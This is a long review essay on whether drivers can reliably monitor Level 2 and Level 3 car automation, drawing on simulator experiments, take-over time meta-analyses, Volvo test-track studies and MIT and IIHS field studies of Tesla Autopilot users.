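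Comparing the two automated drives may be more revealing. Apart from the staged fault, the car behaved identically in both, and only the instructions differed. The experimenters told drivers to supervise at Level 2 but said they could relax at Level 3 unless the car prompted them. Drivers rated the Level 2 drive about as demanding as manual driving and the Level 3 drive as easier. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023), which covers 23 drivers in what appears to be the same experiment, reports that people were sleepier at Level 3 than when driving by hand.

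Both explanations may be right about different drivers, or about the same driver at different times. Supervising properly is tiring, but a driver who stops supervising has too little to do. A Level 2 system needs a driver who supervises properly, and for that driver the carmakers' premise that watching takes less effort than driving looks doubtful.

Scanlon and colleagues had 28 participants spend an hour driving by hand in a simulator and another hour monitoring while the car drove itself. In every ten-minute stretch, a standard measure of eye closure was at least twice as high during monitoring as during manual driving. Brain rhythms that the researchers associate with fatigue were also stronger during monitoring. Yet participants did not rate themselves as sleepier after monitoring than after manual driving, which suggests that drivers may not notice how drowsy they have become.

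Despite all this, participants had an error rate below 2 per cent in both conditions when responding to cars at the roadside. Their responses slowed slightly over the hour of monitoring and stayed fairly stable in manual driving, but the differences at particular times were too small to be reliable. Scanlon and colleagues think the task was too easy, because each car stayed in view until the driver had passed it. They note that Körber and colleagues had also found signs of fatigue without slower reactions in an easy task. A drowsy driver may therefore still notice a conspicuous hazard, and Greenlee's drivers may have failed partly because their hazards were so hard to see.

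In the hour-long drives, two of the three brain rhythms increased at about the same rate in both kinds of driving. The monitoring drivers differed mainly in starting from a higher level, and their eyes were already closed more in the first ten minutes. A 2017 simulator study, *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, reported a similar early effect. Drivers therefore seem to lose some attention when they stop steering rather than gradually, so a break every half-hour would not restore it.

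None of these recordings measures vigilance directly, and the researchers interpret them inconsistently. In the test-track study of sleepiness, Figalová and colleagues found stronger theta waves at the front of the head in manual driving than at Level 3, and treated them as a sign of mental workload. Scanlon and colleagues found stronger theta waves during monitoring and treated them as a sign of fatigue. The brain data are reasonable evidence that a monitoring driver is in a different state from one who is steering, but much weaker evidence of why the two states differ.

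### When watching works

The best evidence that drivers can stay attentive while only watching comes from a 2014 review by de Winter, Happee, Martens and Stanton. They combined studies of adaptive cruise control and of highly automated driving, in which the car also steers. Drivers rated their workload at about 44 out of 100 in manual driving, 39 with adaptive cruise control and 23 with high automation. Drivers who were motivated or instructed to look for objects around the car could have better situation awareness with automation than in manual driving. When they turned to other tasks, their awareness was worse than in manual driving.

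This supports the carmakers' premise that drivers can use the attention automation frees to watch the road, and the researchers, including Martens, have no obvious wish to defend Level 2. But the review also found that drivers with high automation completed more than two and a half times as many tasks on an in-car display as manual drivers did.

Instructions alone cannot explain why the review seems to contradict Greenlee's experiments, because Greenlee also told drivers to look for hazards. But the studies also made different comparisons. The review compared drivers using automation with manual drivers, often over fairly short drives, whereas a vigilance experiment compares the same drivers at the beginning and end of a long drive. Drivers using automation could start with an advantage and lose it. The results of Scanlon and colleagues hint at this. Their participants responded a little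 faster in the first twenty minutes of monitoring than in manual driving, but the advantage then disappeared. The early difference was not statistically significant, so this is only a possible explanation.

The rarity of events probably matters too. A person who has just found several objects has good reason to keep looking for the next one, while a driver who has found nothing wrong for a month does not. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) cites the 2014 review for a more general warning that results in this field depend heavily on the automation, the traffic and the instructions. An experimenter can therefore make drivers look like better monitors by using a short drive with frequent, visible hazards and clear instructions, or like worse ones by using a longer drive in fog.

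### The taller the tree

According to the lumberjack hypothesis, the more work automation does, the worse people cope when it fails. The name comes from the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload while everything works, but it should also leave the person less aware of the situation.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 18 experiments on people working with automation. Lu and colleagues report that it supported the hypothesis. Onnasch and colleagues found that the harm was most likely once automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose what to do. A car that warns of a hazard should therefore be less risky in this respect than one that decides how to respond to it. Stanton made roughly the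 same case for background automation.

The human-factors researchers Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged this in 2019. They argued that a trade-off found mostly in simplified laboratory tasks might not exist in complex workplaces, and they did not find it when trained operators ran a simulated nuclear power plant. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment had not properly tested how people cope when automation fails. Both criticisms are reasonable, because eighteen small experiments can produce similar results and still share the same artificial features, and one demanding study that finds no effect is weak evidence that the effect never occurs.

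It is unclear whether driving is more like a laboratory task or work in a nuclear plant. A motorway is more complicated than most laboratory tasks, but nuclear operators have long training and work in teams, while a driver usually supervises alone and may never have practised for a failure. If expertise kept the operators attentive, their results give little reason to expect the same of car owners.

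The hypothesis also needs care when applied to the SAE levels. Lu and colleagues mention a rival picture, the "uncanny valley", in which the most hazardous systems are the intermediate ones that still need a human monitor. The two ideas are compatible, because a driver's poor response to a failure is dangerous only if the system relies on the driver to catch it, and Level 4 systems are designed not to. Below that level, the hypothesis predicts how badly a driver will cope with a failure, but not how often failures will occur. A very reliable system could therefore have a worse monitor and still crash less.

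### A forty-minute test is not a commute

In Greenlee's 2019 experiment, a dangerous car appeared on average every 37 seconds in the fast version and every 75 seconds in the slow one. Corcoran and colleagues reported in the same year that drivers of one advanced partially automated car had to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two and a half to four hours at 60 mph. The experimental hazards were more than a hundred times as frequent as these interventions, and the experiment was much shorter than the average time between them.

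Researchers can hardly avoid staging frequent hazards. They need dozens to measure a decline in attention within 40 minutes, and if they stage only one fault, as Figalová and colleagues did, they learn very little about each driver. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) gave each of their 48 participants six actual or potential hazards in every simulated drive. That is a sensible way to study hazard perception, but it cannot show how people keep watch when hazards almost never occur.

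Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance tasks and those used to study vigilance in driving. They also found major differences between simulator and road experiments in the instructions and the surroundings. They concluded that it was still an open question what vigilance means in real driving. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2024) still described a standard detection task as unproven for measuring changes in vigilance in partially automated cars on the road.

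The artificial conditions distort the results in both directions. Fog, third-of-a-second glimpses and a dead straight road probably make drivers look worse than they would on an ordinary trip, where they could also talk to a passenger or stop for coffee. But Greenlee's team took away participants' phones before the 2019 drive, and people have a reason to try hard when they know a researcher is recording every response. Participants still missed more hazards as the drive went on.

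The largest difference between test participants and owners is experience. Most participants first use the automation on the day of the test, when it is still interesting and they have little reason to trust it. An owner may use the same system on the same road twice a day for months, which is long enough to become complacent. Complacency is separate from the vigilance decrement, which can affect even a driver who is trying to watch. A laboratory session can measure the decrement, but it ends too soon for much complacency to develop. To study complacency, researchers have to record where owners look while driving their own cars, after the novelty has worn off.

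## Can a driver who is watching still act in time?

A driver who stays attentive despite the vigilance decrement may see every hazard and still hit one. Between seeing the row of cones and steering safely round it, the driver has to go through roughly six steps:

1. Notice that something on the road, or in the car's behaviour, has changed.
2. Understand the situation, including the traffic alongside and behind.
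3. Decide that the car will not cope.
4. Move hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals.
5. Steer or brake, and regain a feel for how the car responds.
6. Stabilise the car in a safe lane at a safe speed.

The steps can overlap, and a startled driver may grab the wheel before understanding what is happening. Someone driving by hand skips the third step and most of the fourth. A Level 3 driver gets help with the third, because a take-over request (the sound or light that prompts the driver to take control) removes the need to judge whether the car will cope. A Level 2 driver may have to make that judgment alone, while the car still seems to be driving normally.

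### How fast drivers respond to a warning

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) tested how much warning a distracted driver needs. In a BMW simulator, 32 of the company's employees worked on a visually demanding tablet task while the car drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it prompted them. After about fourteen minutes, the car in front swerved and revealed an accident in their lane. At the same moment, a tone and a dashboard icon prompted them to take over, either five or seven seconds before they would hit the crashed vehicles.

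With five seconds' warning, drivers first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27. With seven seconds, they took longer, braking after 3.10 seconds and steering after 3.65. They spent part of the extra time deciding and part carrying out the manoeuvre.

A second group came upon the same accident while driving manually. They heard no tone, yet reacted in about half the time and manoeuvred much more gently. Peak acceleration in the five-second condition averaged 6.8 m/s² after automation and 2.9 m/s² in manual driving. In the seven-second condition, the averages were 5.7 and 1.8 m/s². Only a minority of the drivers who changed lanes after automation looked over their shoulder to check the blind spot, so some might have hit another car if one had been there.

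Lack of time does not fully explain the harsh manoeuvres. Drivers with seven seconds' warning had more time left after their first response than the manual drivers in the five-second condition, and still manoeuvred harder. But the manual comparison rests on only thirteen people, and the automated group had been looking at a tablet, which the researchers chose as a worst case. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about drivers who are already watching the road. Louw and colleagues' small study is more relevant because it included drivers who were watching, and they still swerved harder than those who had been steering.

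The best-known average take-over time comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The paper defines take-over time as the interval between the warning or hazard and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, and averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

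Takeover times vary too widely for 2.72 seconds to be treated as a fixed human reaction time. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average in the most urgent situations and 3.95 in the least urgent. In studies that compared conditions directly, drivers holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer, and drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment took one second less. A carmaker that designs for the average time of practised participants may therefore expect too fast a response from an owner facing a first failure.

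The meta-analysis gives some support to the view that a watching driver can act in time. Level 2 drivers took an average of 2.14 seconds to respond, against 2.80 at higher levels. They were still about half a second faster in a statistical model that accounted for urgency, warnings and handheld devices. This is what one would expect if they were watching the road, as Level 2 requires.

However, only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a take-over request. In studies that tested drivers both with and without a warning, the warning saved 0.58 seconds on average. Drivers in the 34 unwarned conditions were still slightly faster than the rest, at 2.40 seconds, probably because they faced different situations. Their average therefore cannot serve as an estimate for silent failures.

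The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted, because they have no take-over time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn against using their results to infer crash risk or to set a safe warning time. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and a fast response can be a dangerous one. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) credits the meta-analysis with showing that drivers also perform better when they have more time to take over, but the meta-analysis measured only take-over time. The evidence on how well drivers take over comes from individual experiments such as Gold's and from earlier, smaller reviews.

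Very short warnings usually fail. iMotions, a company that sells research software, summarises an experiment in which drivers were watching a video when the automation switched off. Few drivers given two seconds' warning got past the hazard safely, but most of those given five or eight seconds did.

### A test without a warning

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when the car gave no warning. Researchers from Volvo Cars ran three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing automation. Each person supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for half an hour, following another car at up to 70 km/h. The lead car then swerved round a stationary obstacle, revealing it about three seconds ahead. The obstacle was either a balloon made to look like a car or a filled rubbish bag.

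In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise and no reminders. All of them looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, and eleven looked away for more than eight. One looked at the centre of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, and only one driver had started steering before it did.

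The researchers then tried to fix the problem. In the second experiment, drivers read a two-page manual on the car's limitations and their responsibility for safety. In the third, drivers had half an hour of classroom training with videos explaining that the car did not detect objects on the road. A researcher in the back seat watched each driver's face on video and triggered a reminder if the driver looked away for too long. Half the drivers in the third experiment also had to keep their hands on the wheel. This time the car neither braked nor gave a warning.

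| Training | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on road | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Classroom | Eyes on road | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom | Eyes on road | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| Classroom | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |

The reminders got drivers to look at the road much more and to keep their hands on the wheel when told to. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the obstacle. Neither training nor holding the wheel made a reliable difference, though the groups of fifteen were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

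In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the videos of the same 76 people and found that all but one looked at the road throughout the last two seconds. The drivers also had an earlier chance to see the obstacle. It came into view as they drove over a crest 11 seconds before reaching it (14 seconds according to Victor and colleagues), and then the lead car hid it again.

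"Eyes on the threat" is a slight simplification, though. In the third experiment, about 38 per cent of the drivers who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who did not crash. Some of the drivers who crashed probably lost useful time by looking away, even if they were looking at the obstacle when they hit it.

### Waiting for the car to act

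Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers who crashed had mostly expected the car to deal with the obstacle. One told the interviewer, "No I did not do it because I trusted the car." Others thought the car would brake and realised too late that it would not. On a seven-point scale, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle.

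Pipkorn and colleagues traced the delay to the time between drivers' surprise and their steering. Drivers with high and low trust both showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, but the low-trust drivers steered 1.9 seconds before reaching it and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. All 21 crashes occurred among the 46 high-trust drivers. About a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked.

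This points to the third step, deciding that the car will not cope. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2018) offers a theory of why this decision comes late. In this theory, drivers continually predict what their senses will register and act to reduce any mismatch. An obstacle's image grows as the car approaches it. A driver who expects the car to brake expects the image to grow for a while first, so nothing seems wrong until very late. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this account, in which adaptive cruise control failed silently and its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control.

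This result is more troubling for the monitoring position than ordinary distraction would be. A cabin camera can detect a driver looking at a phone, but a driver who watches the obstacle and waits for the car to brake looks the same to the camera as one who is about to take over. As with complacency, a car that drives better could make the problem worse.

Drivers also have some reason to wait, because in the first experiment the car started braking two seconds before impact and could still stop in time. At 70 km/h, a driver who brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop. A driver who waits until the two-second mark to see whether the car will brake has only about 0.6 seconds to start braking if it does not. The driver might still swerve, but can no longer count on stopping. Drivers who get used to a car that brakes late but successfully may therefore learn to wait too long.

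*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study of a malfunctioning system, reached the even harsher conclusion that drivers are generally unsuitable as monitors if they have to recognise the danger themselves by comparing what the car is doing with what it should be doing.

The Volvo experiments do not quite justify such a broad verdict, since 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle. No one was tested driving manually, so the 28 per cent who crashed may include some who would have hit it anyway. The participants worked for the company that made the car, which may have raised their trust in it. They knew they were on a test track with researchers on board, and some said afterwards that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. Drivers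 also rated their trust only after the event, so those who had done nothing might have said they trusted the car in order to explain their inaction.

*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, by Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, offers some support for driver monitoring. Drivers who later crashed had tended to look at the road less during the preceding half-hour, to stare too fixedly at its centre, or to respond slowly to reminders. An algorithm that combined these signs was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed. If this result holds up, a camera can detect signs of excessive trust, and distraction contributed more to the crashes than the final seconds suggest. But the algorithm was based on only 21 crashes, so it needs testing on new drivers.

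### Getting the feel of the car back

A driver who decides in time still has to steer well. *Getting back into the loop* (Mole, Lappi and colleagues, 2019) describes manual driving as coordinating gaze and steering. A driver who has been steering for the past few minutes has a fresh sense of how far the car turns for a given movement of the wheel, which a driver who has only been watching lacks.

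Speed makes this harder, because the same turn of the wheel moves a fast car sideways sooner than a slow one. People judge their speed partly from optic flow, the streaming of the scene past them as they move. *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving* (Mole, Markkula and colleagues, 2019) reports that people do not adjust properly to changes in this flow while the car is driving itself. A driver who takes over after the car has sped up might therefore steer at first as if it were still going slowly, although this is an inference from the paper's result.

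*Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports that simulator studies have found worse manual driving, delayed responses and more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres after automation. Gold's drivers fit this pattern, but they were also surprised, rushed and poorly informed about the traffic, any of which could make a person steer abruptly. A cleaner test would give drivers plenty of time and a clear view, and measure whether their steering was still poor. If it was, even attentive drivers would need recent practice steering that car at that speed.

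### Four seconds from a stopped vehicle

A calculation shows how much a short delay can matter. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when its driver first sees a stopped vehicle 120 metres ahead, four seconds away. The automation does nothing, and once the driver brakes, the car slows at 7 m/s² (hard braking on a dry road).

If a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 120 metres ahead and can brake at 7 m/s², it needs *v*²/(2*a*) = 900/14, or about 64 metres, to stop once braking begins. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to brake, the car travels 45 metres before braking and stops after 109 metres, 11 metres short of the obstacle. If the driver takes 2.7 seconds, close to the meta-analysis average, the car travels 81 metres before braking, which leaves 39 metres. It then hits the obstacle at √(900 − 2 × 7 × 39), or about 19 m/s (68 km/h).

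The extra 1.2 seconds turns a near miss into a very serious crash. The latest moment at which the driver can brake and still stop in time is about 1.86 seconds after seeing the vehicle. Even the Level 2 average of 2.14 seconds is too slow, and leads to a crash at about 39 km/h. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different outcomes:

| Situation | Brakes after 1.5 s | Brakes after 2.7 s |
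|---|---|---|
| As described | Stops with 11 m to spare | Hits at 68 km/h |
| Speed of 25 m/s (90 km/h) | Stops with 38 m to spare | Stops with 8 m to spare |
| Braking at only 5 m/s² | Hits at 44 km/h | Hits at 81 km/h |
| Vehicle visible from 160 m | Stops with 51 m to spare | Stops with 15 m to spare |

Speed and visibility matter as much as reaction time, and on a slippery road even the quick driver crashes. The calculation also assumes that the driver brakes fully at once. Take-over time is usually measured only to the first press of the pedal, so real drivers would do somewhat worse. In other respects the calculation is pessimistic, because an automatic emergency brake might activate, or the driver could swerve into an empty lane. In the Volvo experiments, almost everyone who avoided the obstacle did so by steering.

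The least realistic assumption may be that the driver's delay stays the same when the vehicle is visible from further away. A driver who expects the car to brake may use the extra distance to wait longer.

### When there is no emergency

Those who defend the driver's role as a monitor can reply that researchers mostly stage emergencies. Zhang and colleagues could classify 492 averages by urgency, and 295 of them came from the most urgent category, which includes collisions eight seconds away or less. Many real hand-backs happen with plenty of notice, at a motorway exit or the end of a mapped road.

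A slow take-over in such conditions is no cause for alarm, because drivers who have time tend to use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, and generally should. The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show* reported that people in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to switch to manual control. The slower drivers may have been able to act faster. The longest average in the meta-analysis, nearly twenty seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a sixty-second countdown.

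Drivers can also take over before a failure, when they see something the car tends to handle badly. For example, a driver who has seen the car struggle at roadworks can take over well before reaching them. Tesla drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said they had become more willing to switch the automation off after it braked hard for no reason.

This protects drivers only from failures they have learned to expect. In Volvo's second experiment, the car drifted out of its lane fifteen minutes before the rubbish bag appeared, and six of the sixteen drivers did nothing. The drift should have made it fairly clear that the car could make mistakes, but five of the sixteen still hit the bag.

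## What do drivers do on real roads?

The drivers on Volvo's test track met one staged obstacle after half an hour. To study how owners drive on real roads over months, researchers can fit recorders to their cars and let them drive as they please. The *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) describes one such project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which collects video, audio and vehicle data for up to several years. The project produced the best field evidence so far that a driver can act as a monitor.

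In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Lex Fridman and colleagues (2019) studied Tesla owners who used Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system. The cars covered 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8 per cent) on Autopilot. The researchers examined 18,928 disengagements, the moments when Autopilot switches off, and found that drivers caused nearly all of them. In initial results from the same project, the car started only 0.5 per cent of disengagements, according to *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* (della Cava, 2018).

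Annotators marked the disengagements that involved a "tricky situation", such as a bend, another car or a wall too close to the lane. Several people then judged each case until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time. They found no late responses in roughly 8,700 cases.

Reports of the total differ. The paper's abstract gives 8,729, while a summary by the Slashdot user Rei, in *MIT Study*, gives 8,682. MobileSyrup's *MIT study determines Tesla drivers remain vigilant when using Autopilot* (2019) lists 7,869 cases in which the driver acted before the situation became a problem, 813 in which the driver corrected it rapidly, and 47 in which the car did. The lower total probably leaves out the last group, since the first two add up to 8,682 and all three to 8,729. In Rei's percentages, only about half of the 813 are counted as rapid responses and the rest as "other".

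Fridman's group said the drivers had shown "functional vigilance". The term covers both noticing critical signals, as in Mackworth's clock test, and choosing when and where to let the car drive. An owner who switches Autopilot off before a row of cones counts as vigilant. That seems fair, since good judgement about when to use a system is part of using it safely. But in about nine cases out of ten the driver acted early, and nobody can tell from those cases whether Autopilot would have failed or whether the driver would have caught the failure.

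### The moments the study could not see

The sample consists of moments when Autopilot switched off, almost always because the driver had stepped in. If a driver was looking at a phone while Autopilot steered through a difficult bend, Autopilot stayed on and the moment wasn't counted. Crashes and late grabs at the wheel should have been recorded, so their absence is informative, but it can't be used to estimate how often drivers were inattentive and lucky.

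The judgement of timeliness was also subjective, as acknowledged in the abstract. None of the recorded drives ended in a crash, so annotators judged only responses that had turned out well enough. Agreement between annotators makes careless errors less likely, but they could all have been too lenient.

The drivers may also have been unrepresentative. The most detailed criticism is The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*, by the journalist Edward Niedermeyer. He notes that MIT recruited owners through flyers, social networks, online forums and word of mouth, and that some of those forums were strongly pro-Tesla. Such owners might drive with special care for a study that could vindicate their car. Niedermeyer also objects that the paper had not been peer-reviewed. He discloses that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter and that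 this affected his view of the work, but his point about recruitment does not depend on his opinion of Fridman.

Fridman and colleagues cautioned that the owners they studied were "tech savvy", that the sample had no high-risk group such as teenagers, and that problems might develop over longer periods than they had studied. They also warned against treating the result as a measure of Autopilot's overall safety, which Musk left out when he quoted the paper.

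Cameras may change how people drive, though perhaps not for long. One Slashdot reader who said he was a participant wrote that he had cameras installed in September 2016 and remembered them perhaps 1 per cent of the time. He said he had learned that Autopilot handled the crest of a rise badly, and that he watched for stopped cars, construction zones and exits. This is one unverified account, but it fits the behaviour the researchers describe.

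### What zero failures can rule out

The failure rate may be above zero even when no failures are found in thousands of cases. Suppose the driver has the same small probability *p* of responding too late in each tricky situation, and the situations are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* situations is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *n* = 8,682, this chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/8,682, or 1 in 2,900. At 95 per cent confidence, the data therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 in 2,900, but not lower ones.

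Over the study's 112,500 miles, the same limit works out to one late response per 37,500 miles. An owner who drove 10,000 miles a year on Autopilot could respond too late about once every four years without contradicting the study. Most late responses would not cause a crash, so this limit cannot be compared directly with crash rates. To show with the same confidence that the death rate was below the one per 100 million miles that Norman cites, the study would have needed about 300 million miles without a death, more than 2,000 times the distance it covered.

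The independence assumption makes even these limits too optimistic. A careful driver who handles one tricky situation well will probably handle the next few hundred well too, so thousands of cases from one person are much weaker evidence than the same number from different people. In May 2018 the project had 34 owners sharing 22 cars. If the later paper drew on about as many owners, the most cautious approach is to count each owner once. Even if none of the 34 failed, up to about 8 per cent of similar owners could still miss at least one situation over a comparable period, at 95 per cent confidence.

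If a few drivers account for most of the danger, a study can record a very large number of good responses without including any of those drivers.

### A system that kept its drivers busy

According to Rei's summary, the researchers attributed their result to drivers learning the system's limits by using it, and to tricky situations coming up often enough to stop them trusting it too much. The figures support the second explanation. Drivers or the car switched Autopilot off about once every six miles, and a disengagement coincided with a tricky situation about once every thirteen miles, or roughly every twelve minutes at motorway speed.

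The events these owners were watching for were therefore not very rare, so their task was closer to that of Mackworth's volunteers than to that of someone supervising a car that goes wrong once a year. The paper supports the claim that drivers can monitor a fairly poor system, but its explanation implies that they would do worse with a better one.

The hardware was already ageing when the paper appeared. Fewer than a quarter of the cars had Tesla's second-generation hardware, and most of the miles were driven on older software. Musk has been less positive about experienced owners. In a remark that Niedermeyer quotes, he said serious Autopilot accidents almost always involved an experienced user, and he blamed complacency more than a failure to understand the system.

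### Where owners look

A later paper from the MIT project measured where drivers looked instead of judging their responses. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) studied 290 highway disengagements, all chosen by the drivers and none in an emergency. The researchers built a statistical model of how long drivers looked at each place and where they looked next, before and after taking over.

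With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time and made fewer of the off-road glances that help with driving. Their most frequent and longest off-road glances were unrelated to driving and went down or towards the centre of the dashboard. Of these, 22 per cent lasted more than two seconds. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) summarises the paper and reports that this share was 425 per cent higher than in manual driving, which implies a manual share of about 4 per cent. Drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for longer in between, according to a passage that Electrek quotes.

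This is consistent with the 2019 result. Owners may look away for longer and still respond in time because they choose quiet moments or know where the car struggles. But the two papers concern different premises of the case for the driver as monitor. Fridman's result suggests that drivers rarely fail when they do step in. Morando's suggests that drivers don't give the road all the attention that automation frees up, and the case depends most on whether they do.

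The danger of these long glances is harder to judge. Researchers have linked glances of more than two seconds to a higher crash risk, but largely by studying people driving by hand. An Autopilot car will usually keep its lane during a three-second glance, so the glance may be less dangerous most of the time, but it is as dangerous as ever if the car is heading for something it has not detected. Owners may also tend to use Autopilot on easy roads, where they would have looked away more anyway.

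Ebel and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different make of car. They analysed 10,139 sequences of touchscreen use from more than 100 Mercedes test vehicles, which employees also drove for errands and leisure. A stereo camera behind the steering wheel tracked the driver's eyes. Glances at the screen were 20 per cent longer on average at Level 2 than in manual driving, and the odds of a glance longer than two seconds were 3.6 times as high. They adjusted for speed and bends but not for traffic. The results also concern drivers who were already using the screen, and only 714 of the sequences took place at Level 2.

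With adaptive cruise control alone (Level 1), the odds of a long glance were already 2.7 times as high as in manual driving. Much of the increase therefore seems to come with automatic speed control, before the car also takes over the steering at Level 2. Blaming Level 2 for long glances leaves this earlier increase unexplained, and few people regard Level 1 as a crisis.

*Visual attention and steering wheel control* examines when the change happens by following 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic from when they switched Autopilot on until they switched it off. Immediately after switching it on, drivers looked down and at the centre screen more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 per cent. A vigilance decrement would have taken longer to appear. The owners seem to have adopted a more relaxed way of driving as soon as the car took over, which fits the early changes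 in the simulator studies.

Drivers behave differently when the car ends the automation on its own. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) report that drivers then looked at the road in shorter glances and switched often between the road and the instrument display. They were probably trying to find out what the automation was doing. Owners who take over smoothly when they choose to may therefore not do as well when the car hands back control unprompted.

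### Twelve drivers in Warwickshire

Banks and colleagues analysed video of twelve people driving a Tesla Model S on public roads and motorways in England, looking for awkward moments rather than averages. The drivers were aged 20 to 49, had all used driver-assistance systems before, and each drove for about 40 minutes. The experimenters told them that they were responsible for safety in every mode, and a safety driver sat beside them.

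Eleven of the twelve drivers went hands-free for at least a minute at some point. The car displayed 20 reminders to hold the wheel, and drivers did not respond to seven of them until a sound came on. Banks and colleagues calculate that the hands-free time before these reminders totalled 21.75 minutes in about eight hours of driving. This is a minimum because it excludes any shorter spells.

Drivers who took their hands off the wheel did not always stop watching the road. One driver let go as soon as Autopilot came on and seemed to be watching the surroundings. The driver missed the visual reminder to hold the wheel, was confused by the sound that followed, and took the wheel only when the safety driver said to, after 77 seconds. Banks and colleagues see this as a paradox, because a driver who watches the road as instructed may lose track of what the car's display shows.

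Losing track of the display led to mode confusion, in which a driver believes the automation is in one state when it is in another. This happened five times, to four drivers. One wanted to see whether Autopilot would take a motorway exit and asked aloud, "will it do it?" The driver then switched Autopilot off with a light touch on the wheel and didn't notice. For a moment nobody was steering, though the driver's hands were still hovering beside the wheel. The driver then took hold and assured the others, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it".

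This type of error rarely comes up in the debate about vigilance. The driver was alert, interested and looking at the road, but did not know whether the car was driving itself. More practice might help, although Banks and colleagues cite a single-driver study by Mica Endsley as a sign that experience does not fully prevent the error.

Other lapses were more ordinary. One driver drank coffee for about eleven seconds with no hands on the wheel, and also turned round to talk to the experimenter without glancing back at the road. Banks and colleagues admit that people driving manually drink coffee too.

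The researchers conclude that designers have given drivers an impossible task, and that a person should either keep control of steering or speed, or leave the control loop altogether. The twelve drives are not enough to support that conclusion on their own. There was no manual driving for comparison and no eye tracking, and the original experiment had prompted drivers to give up and take back control at set points. The researchers also report that most drivers did take on the monitoring role. Their argument for abandoning it comes mainly from earlier vigilance research, and the videos illustrate how monitoring goes wrong.

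### A month with a new car

Forty minutes is too short to see habits form, but *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people for a month each. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, ran the study jointly with MIT. Twelve of the participants were men, and none had used partial automation before. Each received half an hour of instruction and an hour of training on the road, then took home a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to use as their own.

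They drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot, and the car gave 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles. Each reminder was only visual at first. If the driver did not respond, the car added sounds, and eventually slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Mueller and colleagues analysed video from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
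|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stayed at the first stage | 793 | 1,104 |
| Estimated rate per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated | 38 | 9 |
| Estimated rate per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

By the fourth week, drivers were setting off more reminders than in the first week but rarely letting them escalate. Around the first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over that period. Time spent on things unrelated to driving rose by 9 points, and so did time spent looking down or over the shoulder. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how the reminders worked and used the gaps between them.

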